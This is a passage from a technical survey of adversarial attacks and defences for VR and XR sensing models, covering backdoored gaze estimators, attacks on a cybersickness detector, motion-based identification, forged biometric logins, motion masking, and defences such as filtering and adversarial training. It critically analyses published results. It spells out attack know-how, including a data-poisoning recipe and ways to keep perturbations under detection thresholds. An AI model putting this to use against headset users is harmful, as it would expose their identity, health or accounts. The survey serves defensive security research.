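These figures describe changes to the 54 summary numbers, not to eye movements. The numbers depend on each other, so fewer saccades (the quick jumps between fixations) would also change the ratio of saccades to fixations. FGSM treats each number separately, so there may be no eye movement that produces the altered set. Changing joint coordinates without keeping the bone lengths causes the same problem, but here the attack did not correct for it.

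Hagestedt and colleagues call most of the changes small because they were smaller than the average distance between two unaltered samples. That standard is lenient, since the average change in the untargeted attack was 4.35, more than half the average distance of 7.76 between reading samples.

As with gestures, the wearer is perhaps the most likely to use such an attack, for example to hide what they are reading from an app that receives their gaze data. They would need software that alters the data before the app receives it, because nobody could control their blinks and saccades precisely enough while reading.

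### Backdoors tied to a gaze direction

An attacker who can tamper with training data doesn't need to compute a perturbation for each victim. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecureGaze*, showed how this works for networks that estimate gaze from images of the whole face. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a red square, to a small share of the training images and replaces their correct gaze labels with one chosen direction, $y_T$. Training then minimises

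$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\|G(x)-y\|_1+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\|G(A(x))-y_T\|_1$$

where $A$ adds the trigger. The first sum keeps the network accurate on ordinary images, so a developer who tests only on those sees nothing wrong. The second sum falls only if the network gives the same answer for many different faces and gaze directions. The trigger is what these images have in common, so the network learns to output $y_T$ whenever the trigger appears.

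Du and colleagues evaluated five digital attacks. The table gives the average distance of the estimate from the attacker's chosen direction, and from the true gaze, when the trigger is present:

| Attack | Trigger | MPIIFaceGaze: from target / from true gaze | GazeCapture: from target / from true gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed red square | 3.25° / 14.8° | 1.09° / 20.0° |
| Clean Label | Fixed pattern, without false labels | 0.72° / 15.4° | 2.45° / 9.85° |
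| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 1.31° / 15.9° | 2.51° / 9.55° |
| IADA | Pattern that differs for each image | 3.19° / 14.4° | 1.54° / 10.6° |
| IBA | Invisible noise that differs for each image | 3.04° / 14.4° | 0.91° / 19.4° |

Clean Label is particularly hard to detect by checking the data. The attacker adds the trigger only to images in which the person is already looking in roughly the chosen direction, so every label is correct. WaNet and IBA leave no visible mark on the images.

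The researchers also tested a physical trigger. They digitally added white squares to training images, then asked four people to wear a piece of white tape on the face while looking at the corners of a monitor. With the tape on, the estimates were on average 0.98° to 1.71° from the attacker's target, compared with 9.77° to 18.9° without it. This is convincing evidence that a digitally planted backdoor can respond to a real object. But the target was straight ahead, a common direction in gaze data, so a target off to one side would have been a harder test. The researchers also don't report how the tape affected a network without the backdoor.

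A gaze backdoor is difficult to detect because the network's output is continuous. A common way to check a classifier is to search, for each label, for the smallest pattern that pushes every image towards that label. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. This is practical with ten labels, but a gaze network can output infinitely many directions. Dividing a field of 50° by 40° into squares 2.5° wide would leave 320 directions to search. At 12 minutes each, the time SecureGaze takes for its single search, the check would take 64 hours. Larger squares would reduce the time but could miss the target.

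Du and colleagues tried letting the search adjust the direction along with the pattern. This version separated backdoored networks from clean ones no better than chance. The network's internal structure also makes the backdoor harder to find. A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so a few strongly activated neurons can decide the answer whatever the others do. The last layer of a gaze network instead computes each component of the direction as a weighted sum of all its neurons:

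$$g_j=w_j\cdot h+b_j$$

Here $h$ contains the neurons' values, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned weights. Every neuron affects the result, so a defender can't find the backdoor by looking for a few suspicious neurons. SecureGaze avoids the long search by looking for a pattern that makes the network's outputs cluster around any value.

All five attacks redirect the estimated gaze to one fixed direction. An attacker who wanted a user to press the wrong button would find a relative shift more useful, such as 2.5° to the left of wherever the person is looking. A relative shift would also leave the estimates spread out, so it might escape a check for clustering.

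Du and colleagues didn't test near-eye images. A backdoor in a headset's eye tracker would need a trigger that the inward cameras can see, perhaps eye make-up or a mark on a lens, and the attacker would have to get poisoned data into the manufacturer's training set. Such poisoning is more plausible against a small company that uses public datasets or a pretrained network than against one that records its own data.

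### Expressions and photorealistic faces

Many headsets animate the wearer's face with a process similar to eye tracking. A network processes close-up images of parts of the face and estimates how strongly the wearer is making each of a set of basic movements, such as opening the jaw or smiling. The software adds these movements to a neutral face, much as SMPL-X does with its expression numbers. If a full smile raises the corner of the mouth by 10 mm, an estimate that is too high by 30% of a full smile raises it 3 mm too far. Hardly anyone would notice a 3 mm error in an avatar's elbow, but at the corner of the mouth it could turn a neutral face into a smirk. This would barely change the average error across all vertices, a common score for whole-body avatars. Researchers testing an attack on expressions should therefore ask viewers which emotion they see.

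Photorealistic avatars add a separate stage in which software learns the person's appearance. A Gaussian head avatar, for example, represents the head as many thousands of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which move according to the expression numbers. The effect of an altered photograph depends on how the software creates the blobs. If a network predicts them from one photograph, an attacker can in principle use the network's gradient to work out how to alter that photograph, as the Tangible Attack does for whole bodies.

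If the software instead fits the blobs to a video, it compares the rendered head with each frame and corrects the differences. Noise that varies independently from frame to frame mostly averages out, shrinking to about a tenth of its original strength over 100 frames of the same view. A pattern that stays in the same place on the skin doesn't average out, but the software would probably reproduce it as a blemish without distorting the face. An attacker might do more damage by misleading the earlier step that locates the face and estimates its pose in each frame.

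### Protecting photographs from avatar makers

Someone who wants to protect their photographs can add noise like the Tangible Attack's before posting them. They don't know which software a stranger will use, so the noise has to work against software it wasn't designed for. The results for whole bodies aren't encouraging, since the Tangible Attack only slightly raised the mesh error of OSX, a network with a different design.

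The change must also survive compression. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each block by the strengths of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds each strength to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 20, an original strength of 43 rounds to 40. A perturbation that raises it to 48 disappears, because 48 also rounds to 40, but one that raises it to 51 survives and grows, because 51 rounds to 60. JPEG usually takes larger steps for fine patterns, so fine-grained noise is the most likely to be lost. A designer can simulate compression while computing the protective change, but the changes that survive are likely to be coarser and easier to see.

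Retraining is harder to plan for. An avatar company can add protected photographs, paired with the correct faces, to its training data and so train its network to ignore the protection. Xu and colleagues' gaze experiments give a rough idea of the effect, although they concern a different task. They retrained three networks on attacked images, then measured the angle between the estimated and true gaze under an attack with a budget of 16. Retraining reduced this error from 60.6° to 50.7° for Full-Face, from 34.5° to 24.8° for Gaze-Net, and from 57.7° to 24.5° for a version of RT-GENE trained on more varied images.

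Retraining therefore reduced the damage but left a large error. That attacker could presumably compute new perturbations for the retrained network. A photograph already online, however, keeps its old perturbation, which may not work against later versions of the avatar software. The protection would also be useless if someone used an unprotected photograph of the same person, perhaps one posted by a friend.

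## Models that judge a user's identity or discomfort

The head and hand measurements that move an avatar can also reveal who is wearing the headset. Software can combine head movement with eye-tracking data to estimate whether the wearer feels sick. Someone who alters these measurements could therefore log in as another person or prevent a sick user from getting relief.

### How a sickness prediction changes the view

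Cybersickness is the nausea, dizziness and eye strain that VR causes in some people. Software can reduce it by blurring the picture or narrowing the field of view, but both make the virtual scene less convincing, so it makes sense to use them only when someone needs them. Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, built a system that decides this automatically. A neural network receives 90 consecutive sets of measurements and predicts one of four levels of sickness, and each level has its own response:

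- **None:** the picture stays as it is.
- **Low:** the software blurs parts of the scene away from where the wearer is looking, roughly as a camera lens would.
- **Medium:** a general blur reduces the visible motion.
- **High:** the field of view narrows.

A very sick user whom the network labels "none" gets no relief, and a healthy user labeled "high" has their view narrowed for no reason. Confusing "high" with "medium" could also do harm, because Kundu and colleagues warn that a general blur may make a very sick person feel worse.

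Kundu and colleagues trained three networks to make the prediction. Two were recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. The third put convolutional layers in front of an LSTM. The training data came from two public datasets. Simulation 2021 has eye-tracking and head-rotation data from 27 people in five VR scenes, including a roller coaster. The researchers left out its heart-rate and skin measurements, which usually need extra sensors. The other dataset, Gameplay, covers 35 people playing a racing game and a flight game. Its 22 inputs include the player's speed and field of view, and facts about the player, such as whether they wear glasses.

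### Three attacks on the sickness detector

Kundu and colleagues attacked these networks with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.1 for each number. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In a common form, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c\,\max\Big(F_l(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq l}F_k(x+\delta),\;0\Big)$$

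where $F_l$ and $F_k$ are the scores for the correct level and another level, as in the constrained attack on skeletons, and $c$ now sets how much a wrong label matters compared with a small change. The second term reaches zero once a wrong level scores as high as the correct one. From then on, only the size of the change matters.

The table gives the range of accuracy across the three networks when the attacker had full access:

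| Attack | Simulation 2021 | Gameplay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90–91% | 92–94% |
| FGSM | 49–56% | 62–64% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 28–33% | 44–48% |
| Carlini-Wagner, up to 1,000 steps | 16–18% | 20–21% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack left the networks less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time among four equally common levels.

Kundu and colleagues describe the changes as small and largely imperceptible, but their own measurements cast doubt on this. For the LSTM, the correlation between the original and altered data was only 0.13 to 0.26, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change, and Kundu and colleagues say that its output follows the original more closely than FGSM's, yet its data had the lowest correlation on both datasets. Either the changes were large or the correlations are wrong.

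The wearer never sees these numbers, so a large change could go unnoticed, but software could check whether they are valid. Simulation 2021 stores each head rotation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. If an attack changes an upright head from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9), the squares add up to 0.84, which isn't a valid rotation. The dataset also stores the same rotation as three angles, which would have to change to match. FGSM and PGD don't enforce either constraint.

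The Gameplay results are even harder to relate to a real headset, because disturbing a sensor cannot change whether the player wears glasses. On Simulation 2021, the LSTM relied heavily on the left eye's position and how far the right eye was open, which may partly reflect how a headset fits a particular person. With so few people in the data, a network could learn which of them tended to get sick instead of learning the signs of sickness. Unless the test data came from people absent from the training data, the network's accuracy on a new wearer could be well below 90% even without an attack.

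The attacks also transferred between networks. On Simulation 2021, Carlini-Wagner perturbations computed on one network reduced another's accuracy to between 37% and 49%, while FGSM perturbations left it at 79% to 89%. On Gameplay, the figures were 48% to 71% for Carlini-Wagner and 59% to 84% for FGSM. Kundu and colleagues conclude that more complex attacks transfer better. This holds for most pairs of networks, but in one Gameplay pair FGSM did the most damage and Carlini-Wagner the least. All the networks learned from the same two datasets, so an attacker who didn't know what data the manufacturer had used would probably do worse.

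### Thirty people on a virtual roller coaster

Kundu and colleagues then tested the attack on 30 volunteers wearing an HTC Vive Pro Eye. Each person rode a virtual roller coaster under three conditions, in varying order: no attack, an attack, and an attack with a defence. They rated their discomfort from 0 to 10 every 30 seconds. The attack used full knowledge of the LSTM, began after one minute and lasted two minutes. Average discomfort was 1.89 without the attack and 4.89 with it. One participant felt so ill during the attack that he left the ride.

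The published confidence intervals for discomfort under attack are inconsistent. The text gives a 95% interval of 2.12 to 2.69, which doesn't include the average of 4.89, while the accompanying table gives 4.26 to 5.54. Even the table's interval seems too narrow, because 30 people with the reported spread of ratings would give an interval of about 3.9 to 5.9. The difference between the two rides is still large enough to be convincing.

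The cause of the discomfort is less clear. The attack could withhold relief, but it could also switch on the wrong blur or narrow the view of someone who felt well. A fourth ride with all the relief measures turned off would have helped separate these effects. If people had also rated that ride 4.9, the attack would have done no more harm than turning the relief measures off.

The attacker would have to break into the headset, the cloud server that runs the network or the connection between them. Kundu and colleagues suggest doing this through phishing or a software flaw, and their test gave the attacker access to both the headset and the cloud. An attacker with that much access has easier options. In their system, the predicted level reaches the relief software as a web request, so the attacker could change "high" to "none" there without altering the sensor data. The attacker could also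 make the wearer sick directly by slowing down the graphics, as in earlier attacks that Kundu and colleagues cite. A perturbation would mainly be useful to someone who could alter the sensor data but not the prediction or the graphics.

### Recognising people by how they move

Movement can identify a VR user almost as reliably as a fingerprint, at least within one game. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, used recordings that 55,541 people had shared to prove their scores in Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time with music. After training on five minutes of data per person, a model picked the right person out of the whole group 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of movement, and 73.20% from 10 seconds.

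The basic method comes from earlier research. The headset and two controllers each supply three numbers for position and three for rotation, or 18 in all. For a short stretch of movement, the software calculates the minimum, maximum, average, median and standard deviation of each, which gives 90 numbers. Nair and colleagues added information about the blocks each player was trying to hit, since people respond differently to the same block. A model built from many decision trees then estimated how likely each player was to have made the movement.

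Longer recordings make a player easier to identify because small differences in movement add up. Suppose each second of movement multiplies the odds of the true player over one particular rival by 1.3. After 10 seconds, the odds have grown by a factor of about 14, and after 100 seconds by a factor of about 250 billion. Real seconds of movement aren't independent, so the evidence accumulates more slowly than this.

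The test recordings came from different playing sessions than the training recordings, so the model didn't simply memorise where someone stood in their room. Height helps tell people apart in a small group, but many of the 55,541 people have nearly the same height, so the model also needs differences in how they move. All the recordings came from one game, though. XR Hub Würzburg's *Motion-Based User Identification* (2025) likewise describes reliable identification as already achievable within a single VR app, which is a narrower claim than saying a model can recognise someone who switches from a game to a business meeting.

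Hiding part of the movement data may do little to protect a user's identity. In *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to identify 500 heavy Beat Saber players from 30 seconds of movement. Their network was right 98% of the time with all the measurements, and 84% with only one number per frame, which described how far the left hand had rotated. The network had trained on more than three hours of data per person, which few companies would have for an occasional user today.

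### Logging in as someone else

An identification model picks one person out of many, while an authentication system checks whether someone is who they claim to be. People who log in want the system to recognise them, as *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) points out, so the system can ask for a particular movement, such as throwing a ball. One common design converts a movement $x$ into an embedding $e(x)$, a list of numbers that should be similar whenever the same person moves. It accepts the login if

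$$\|e(x)-e_u\|<\tau$$

where $e_u$ is the stored embedding for user $u$. A lower threshold $\tau$ keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often.

These systems work best with all or nearly all of a movement, but waiting for it delays the decision. In *Using Motion Forecasting for Behavior-Based Virtual Reality (VR) Authentication*, Li, Banerjee and Banerjee (2024) therefore used a network to forecast the rest of a movement from its beginning. With 41 people throwing a ball, forecasting lowered the equal error rate by an average of 23.85%, which would reduce a rate of 10% to about 7.6%.

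All three later contributed to *Motion Forecasting Attacks on Behavioral Biometric Authentication Systems in Virtual Reality* (2025), which uses forecasting to attack such systems. In principle, an impostor who had recorded only the start of a victim's throw could forecast the rest and submit the completed motion to log in as the victim.

The lower error rate in the 2024 experiment doesn't measure how often such a forgery would succeed, because the forecast there started from a genuine user's movement and helped the system decide sooner. An impostor's forecast would have to reproduce enough of the victim's personal habits to pass the threshold. A network trained mainly on other people's throws might predict a good throw that didn't resemble any particular person's. The impostor would also need to replace the headset's readings with the forged data or perform the throw accurately.

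A forged throw of this kind succeeds by imitating the victim's movement, so even a very accurate recogniser might accept it. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker instead starts with their own movement $x_a$ and adds a small change $\delta$, within the budget, that brings $e(x_a+\delta)$ close to $e_u$. To an onlooker, the avatar would still move like the attacker, but the system would accept it as the victim.

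An imitator needs a recording of the victim, while an attacker who computes a perturbation needs the recogniser or a good substitute for it, and some idea of $e_u$. Training the recogniser on perturbed movements might make perturbations less effective, but it would do little against a good imitation. Asking for a movement that the victim has never made in public would make imitation harder, since the attacker would have nothing to copy.

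### Masking movement to protect the wearer

A person can also change their own movement data so that nobody recognises them. Deep Motion Masking does this for the stream that goes to a game server and to other players. It has to disguise the person while leaving the avatar's actions much the same, so Nair and colleagues trained separate networks to measure the two:

1. The first network compares actions. It learned from pairs of 30-second recordings by different people, some playing the same Beat Saber level and others playing different levels. In tests, it could tell whether the levels matched 99.4% of the time.
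2. The second network compares people. Its pairs always came from different levels, so it couldn't rely on the action. It could tell whether the player was the same 92.8% of the time.
3. An anonymiser receives the movement and 32 random numbers, and produces an altered movement. During training, the first two networks stay fixed and judge its output.
4. A normaliser removes the jitter that the anonymiser adds. It never receives the random numbers or the original movement, so it can remove only the part of the change that is predictable.

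For two recordings of the same person, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their masked versions, $\tilde x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$, the anonymiser's loss has roughly the form

$$L=D_{\text{action}}(x_1,\tilde x_1)+D_{\text{action}}(x_2,\tilde x_2)\pm D_{\text{user}}(\tilde x_1,\tilde x_2)$$

where $D_{\text{action}}$ and $D_{\text{user}}$ are distances according to the first two networks. The last sign is plus if both recordings used the same random numbers and minus if they used different ones. The wearer keeps one set of numbers for a whole session and gets a new set for the next. To a recogniser, they should therefore seem like one consistent person during a session and like someone else the next time.

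This training resembles an adversarial attack on the network that compares people, because the anonymiser learns from that network's gradients. Once trained, the anonymiser can mask a new movement without gradients, using only the current frame and recent ones. The whole process takes less than a millisecond, which is fast enough for live use.

Nair and colleagues tested it on 1,000 players with three recognisers. They compared it with MetaGuard, an earlier system that adds random noise to features such as height and arm span but doesn't alter rotations. In each pair of figures below, the first is for a recogniser trained on unmasked recordings and the second is for one trained on recordings masked in the same way.

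| Treatment | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| MetaGuard | 57.4% / 79.5% | 67.0% / 84.3% | 81.3% / 96.3% |
| Deep Motion Masking | 1.5% / 1.2% | 3.1% / 3.5% | 3.7% / 0.1% |

A random guess among 1,000 players is right 0.1% of the time, so most of the recognisers still did 12 to 37 times better than chance. The one recogniser that did no better than chance had much the same design as the network the anonymiser was trained to fool, so its result may be the least typical.

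A recogniser trained on more masked data might also identify players more accurately. The recognisers that trained on masked data had only one masked session from each player. Since the code for Deep Motion Masking is public, someone with unmasked recordings of a player could mask them hundreds of times with different random numbers and train a recogniser on what stays the same. Nair and colleagues didn't test this. A server could also link many masked sessions through the player's account name and learn from those, but they excluded this case by assuming that nothing like an account name connects the sessions.

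### Whether the masked avatar still works

Most people couldn't tell that a masked avatar had been altered. Nair and colleagues showed 182 people sets of four Beat Saber recordings and asked which one, if any, had been modified. Most of the viewers were experts with at least 100 hours of play. As a control, the researchers counted an unchanged recording as the modified one, and viewers picked it 18% of the time, probably by guessing. They detected Deep Motion Masking only slightly more often than that, and detected MetaGuard nearly three times as often as Deep Motion Masking. The masked movement looked natural to strangers, but a friend who knows how someone moves might still recognise them.

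In simulated games using 1,000 masked recordings, the angle of a player's swing before hitting a block changed by about 5° on average, and the distance between the cut and the centre of the block by about 6.5 cm. Scores changed by only 0.7%, because small errors have little effect on scores in Beat Saber. A shift of 6.5 cm would ruin a pinch or move a pointer to another button, so the masked stream suits the avatar that other people see, but the wearer's own commands need the original data. Nair and colleagues therefore recommend separate channels, and they advise against using their method for telemedicine, remote operation of equipment and competitive gaming.

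### What the 2026 review adds

*SoK: Motion Data Privacy in Extended Reality* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 papers and classifies defences by where they act. It calls methods that change live motion before apps or other users receive it "stream privacy", and counts 27 of them among 50 papers on defences. Such methods don't require wearers to change how they move. They also help against someone who films an avatar and extracts its movements with a keypoint detector, since the avatar already shows the altered motion. But they offer no protection against the headset's manufacturer, which has the original data. Only three of the 50 papers cover ways to disguise movement before the sensors record it, for example by wearing different shoes to change one's gait.

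Ibragimov and colleagues also warn that an attacker can switch to any kind of motion the defence does not alter. Deep Motion Masking alters only head and hand motion, so an app that also received accurate gaze data could try to identify the wearer from it.

Hiding someone's identity may not hide other facts about them. Nair and colleagues argue that a system that prevents identification must in practice also obscure any set of personal attributes that could reveal who someone is. This is plausible for a detailed combination of attributes, but less so for a single common one. About a tenth of people are left-handed, for example, so masking could preserve that fact and still achieve a low identification rate. Most researchers have concentrated on identity, but the review recommends testing defences against several kinds of inference, including those about health and demographics.

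Defences are difficult to compare because group sizes vary so much. The studies in the review tested between 4 and 56,082 people, with a median of 61. An identification rate of 50% is no better than chance for two people but far above chance for 55,000. The figures for Deep Motion Masking, which come from a group of 1,000, therefore can't be compared directly with those from a laboratory study of 20 people.

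In everyday use, the protection masking gives also depends on how many people use it. Although human viewers rarely noticed the masking, Nair and colleagues found that a trained classifier could tell masked movement from ordinary movement with almost 100% accuracy. If only 20 of a platform's 10,000 users masked their movements, anyone with such a classifier could narrow a masked user's identity down to those 20 without recognising any gestures.

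## Defences and how to test them

A headset can block an attack at the sensor, in the model that interprets the readings or in the app that acts on the result. A defence at any of these points may stop a known attack but fail against an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs to get around that defence.

### Shielding, filtering and irregular sampling

Shielding weakens an attack signal before it reaches the sensor. Foam around an IMU absorbs some of the sound, and a magnetic shield can protect the sensor that measures lens spacing. If foam cuts the sound pressure to a tenth, the attacker needs 100 times the power or a speaker about ten times closer. That reduction would stop many attacks from across a room, but perhaps not one from the next seat. Foam also adds bulk and holds in heat, but shielding never raises a false alarm because it doesn't involve detecting attacks.

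A filter has to act before the IMU samples the signal. In the earlier example, an IMU that takes 100 readings a second records a 1,003 Hz tone as a 3 Hz vibration, and software that removed everything at 3 Hz would remove real head movement too. A simple analogue filter with cutoff frequency $f_c$ reduces a much faster tone of frequency $f$ to about $f_c/f$ of its strength, and delays slow movements by about $1/(2\pi f_c)$. Lowering the cutoff from 100 Hz to 10 Hz reduces the 1,003 Hz tone to about a hundredth of its strength instead of a tenth, but increases the delay from 1.6 to 16 milliseconds, about one frame at 60 frames a second. An attacker can respond with a louder tone. If that overloads the amplifier before the filter, it can leave a constant offset that the filter lets through.

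Irregular sampling makes it harder for a fast tone to pass for a slow movement. Suppose a tone of exactly 1,000 Hz produces a false acceleration that peaks at 0.1 m/s². With regular sampling, it can look like a steady 0.1 m/s², which moves the estimated position by 20 cm in two seconds if the cameras don't correct it. If the IMU instead shifts each reading by a random time of up to a millisecond, each reading falls at a random point in the swing of the sensor's mass. The false values then mostly cancel, and the typical error after two seconds is about 1.2 cm. But at 1,003 Hz, even regular sampling gives an error of only about 1 cm, so irregular sampling removes the worst cases and makes little difference otherwise. It doesn't remove the offset from an overloaded amplifier, so an adaptive attacker would try to cause that offset instead.

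There appears to be no published test of these three measures on a commercial headset.

### Checking the IMU against the cameras

When the gyroscope registers a head turn, the camera images should shift to match. Jiang and colleagues propose training a classifier to detect readings that break this relationship or contain the regular waves typical of injected sound, but they didn't build or test one.

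A tracker can make a simpler check with numbers it already has. Let $r_t$ be the difference between the rotation measured by the IMU and the rotation seen by the cameras in frame $t$. An alarm that looks at one frame at a time misses a small error that continues for many frames, so the software can keep a running sum:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+r_t-k)$$

Here $k$ is slightly more than the ordinary difference, and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a limit. An attack that adds a difference of 0.2° per frame at 30 frames a second could turn the estimate by 6° in a second if the cameras didn't correct it. A single-frame limit of 0.3° would miss this attack because each difference is too small. With $k=0.15°$, the sum grows by 0.05° per frame and reaches a limit of 0.5° after ten frames, a third of a second. An attacker who knows $k$ can keep the difference just below it, so the check slows the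 false rotation but doesn't rule it out.

The check also doesn't identify which sensor is wrong, and it fails in the dark or when the images blur. A second IMU would help if it had a different resonant frequency, since one tone would then be unlikely to disturb both equally. The Vision Pro has four IMUs and the Galaxy XR has five, but identical chips might all respond to the same tone. An attacker who could alter the images and the motion readings together, as Chandio and colleagues assume, would not trigger the alarm.

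### The vibration prototype

Jiang and colleagues did build a defence that leaves the judgement to the wearer. They added a vibration motor, which costs about $1, to a PICO 4 Pro. Its strength depends on the speed $v_z$ that the IMU reports along one axis:

$$V=(1-e^{-|v_z|})\,V_{\max}$$

A wearer's head normally moves little in this direction, so strong vibration while the head is still suggests a false reading.

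Five volunteers tried the headset under attack, first without the motor and then with it. They scored 4 if they reported that something was wrong within 10 seconds, 3 within a minute, 2 within five minutes and 1 if they never did. The average score rose from 1.8 to 3.2. Their rating of how immersive the headset felt, also out of 4, fell from 2.8 to 2.6.

The detection scores are totals of 9 and 16 points across five people, and the fall in immersion is a single point. Everyone used the motor second, so they had already experienced the attack once and may have known what to look for. None had worn a headset before, so they had little idea what normal tracking feels like. The published scores don't show how often the motor made people report an attack when there was none. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial in random order, but it is very weak evidence of how many ordinary users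 would notice an attack.

An adaptive attacker could create false movement along a different axis, which doesn't activate the motor, or keep the false movement slow. If the formula takes speed in metres per second, a false drift of 0.1 m/s produces less than a tenth of the maximum vibration.

### Adversarial training

If a false input gets past the sensors, the model can still give the right answer. The usual way to prepare it is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked inputs:

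$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that most increases the loss on example $x$. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss, averaged over the training data.

For the toy pinch detector from the first section, the inner problem has an exact answer. With a limit of 0.05 on each number, an attacker can lower the score by at most 0.175, so a pinch is safe if it scores above 0.175. Training would adjust the weights until most pinches scored above 0.175 and most open hands scored below −0.175. But if a pinch and an open hand differ by less than 0.1 in every number, the attacker can turn both into the same input, and no detector can get both right. This is one reason adversarial training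 often lowers accuracy on ordinary data.

In adversarial training of a neural network, projected gradient descent (PGD) only approximates the worst-case change to each input. Ten steps of PGD require ten extra gradient calculations per batch, so training can take about ten times as long, but the finished model runs as fast as before. An adaptive attacker would make larger changes than the training included, or changes of a different kind.

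Tanaka and colleagues used their bone-length attack, with changes of up to 10%, for adversarial training on HDM05. This made ST-GCN more resistant to the attack, and its accuracy on unaltered movements rose from 86.1% to 89.8%. They present this rise as a counterexample to the usual loss of accuracy. But the accuracy of SGN, the other network they trained, fell from 96.1% to 95.5%. The test set has only about 230 recordings, so the rise amounts to about nine recordings and the fall to one or two.

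Ordinary data augmentation explains the rise fairly well. When Tanaka and colleagues randomly rotated the skeletons during training, without any attack, ST-GCN also reached 89.8%. SGN's standard training already included these rotations, which may be why it gained nothing. The bone-length attack changes only about 30 numbers, so its examples probably work like extra recordings of people with different builds. Training on bone lengths may offer little protection if an attacker switches to CIASA or SMART, which move joints in every frame.

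In the extended BASAR paper from 2022, Diao and colleagues train recognisers on a broader mixture of attacked movements, including some that a body could make and some that violate bone lengths or joint limits. They report better resistance without a loss of ordinary accuracy. Their later benchmark, RobustBenchHAR, has ten attacks and would be a good way to test whether such training also helps against attacks that weren't used in it.

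### Training a pose-transfer network

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust 3D Pose Transfer with Adversarial Learning*, applied adversarial training to networks that copy a pose from one 3D body to another. An avatar service could use such a network to make a cartoon character adopt a user's pose. There is no wrong label to aim for here, so the attack minimises

$$\|F(M_{\text{pose}},M_{\text{id}})-M_{\text{GT}}\|^{-1}$$

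where $M_{\text{pose}}$ is the body that supplies the pose, $M_{\text{id}}$ is the character and $M_{\text{GT}}$ is the correct result. Making the inverse of the error small makes the error large.

Under a one-step attack, adversarial training reduced the error of Chen and colleagues' network from 77.6 to 16.9, in units of $10^{-4}$, and that of an older network, NPT, from 237.6 to 59.0. These figures are averages of squared distances, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. If the meshes are in metres, the typical error of Chen and colleagues' network roughly halved, from 8.8 to 4.1 cm, but people would still notice an error of that size in a hand. Without an attack, the same design had an error of about 0.8 cm on poses it had seen in training.

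Training took 40 hours instead of 15. The network trained on clean poses for the first 200 rounds and on attacked ones for the next 200, because it learned little from attacks made while it was half-trained. Chen and colleagues estimate that using Carlini-Wagner attacks would have taken more than 900 times as long, or about a year and a half.

The main test used the same one-step attack as the training. Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes fail against attacks with many steps, so a long PGD run would be a better test. The main results also give clean-pose errors only for networks trained without attacks, so it is unclear how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean poses. Chen and colleagues show that their network handles raw body scans better than NPT does, but both networks had adversarial training, so this comparison supports the network's design and doesn't show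 that the training helped.

### Noise, smoothing and a guarantee

A developer can also defend a recogniser without retraining it. In their 2020 paper on skeleton attacks, Zheng and colleagues make 50 copies of a movement, add different random noise to each, smooth each copy over five or seven frames and sum the recogniser's scores. A perturbation that pushes a movement just across the boundary between two labels often stops working when noise shifts the movement again.

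The table gives their results at the lower of two noise levels. The cross-view test uses camera angles absent from the training data, and the cross-subject test uses new people. The clean figures are for the original recognisers without the defence.

| Recogniser and test | Clean accuracy, no defence | Defended, attack seeks any wrong label | Defended, attack seeks a chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
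| HCN, cross-view | 91.1% | 62.0% | 79.4% |
| HCN, cross-subject | 86.5% | 50.6% | 67.1% |
| 2s-AGCN, cross-view | 95.1% | 51.0% | 60.8% |
| 2s-AGCN, cross-subject | 88.5% | 42.1% | 42.2% |

According to the paper's introduction, the defence achieves more than 60% accuracy under different settings, but only six of the 16 results across both noise levels exceed 60%. The defence still recovers a good deal of accuracy, since the attack makes undefended networks wrong almost every time.

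Each decision requires 50 runs of the network. In a live system, centred smoothing over seven frames also has to wait for three later frames, which adds a delay of 50 milliseconds at 60 frames a second.

Zheng and colleagues report no attack designed to get past the noise and smoothing, though one would be easy to write. The attacker would calculate the gradient through the smoothing step, average it over many noisy copies of the input and follow the averaged gradient. Smoothing mainly removes changes that flicker from frame to frame, which attacks such as SMART already avoid so that the motion looks natural.

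Zheng and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that holds against any attack up to a certain size, including adaptive ones. If the most common label among the noisy copies has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other label at most $p_B$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, $R$ is about $1.28\sigma$. The probabilities come from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee carries a stated confidence, usually 95%.

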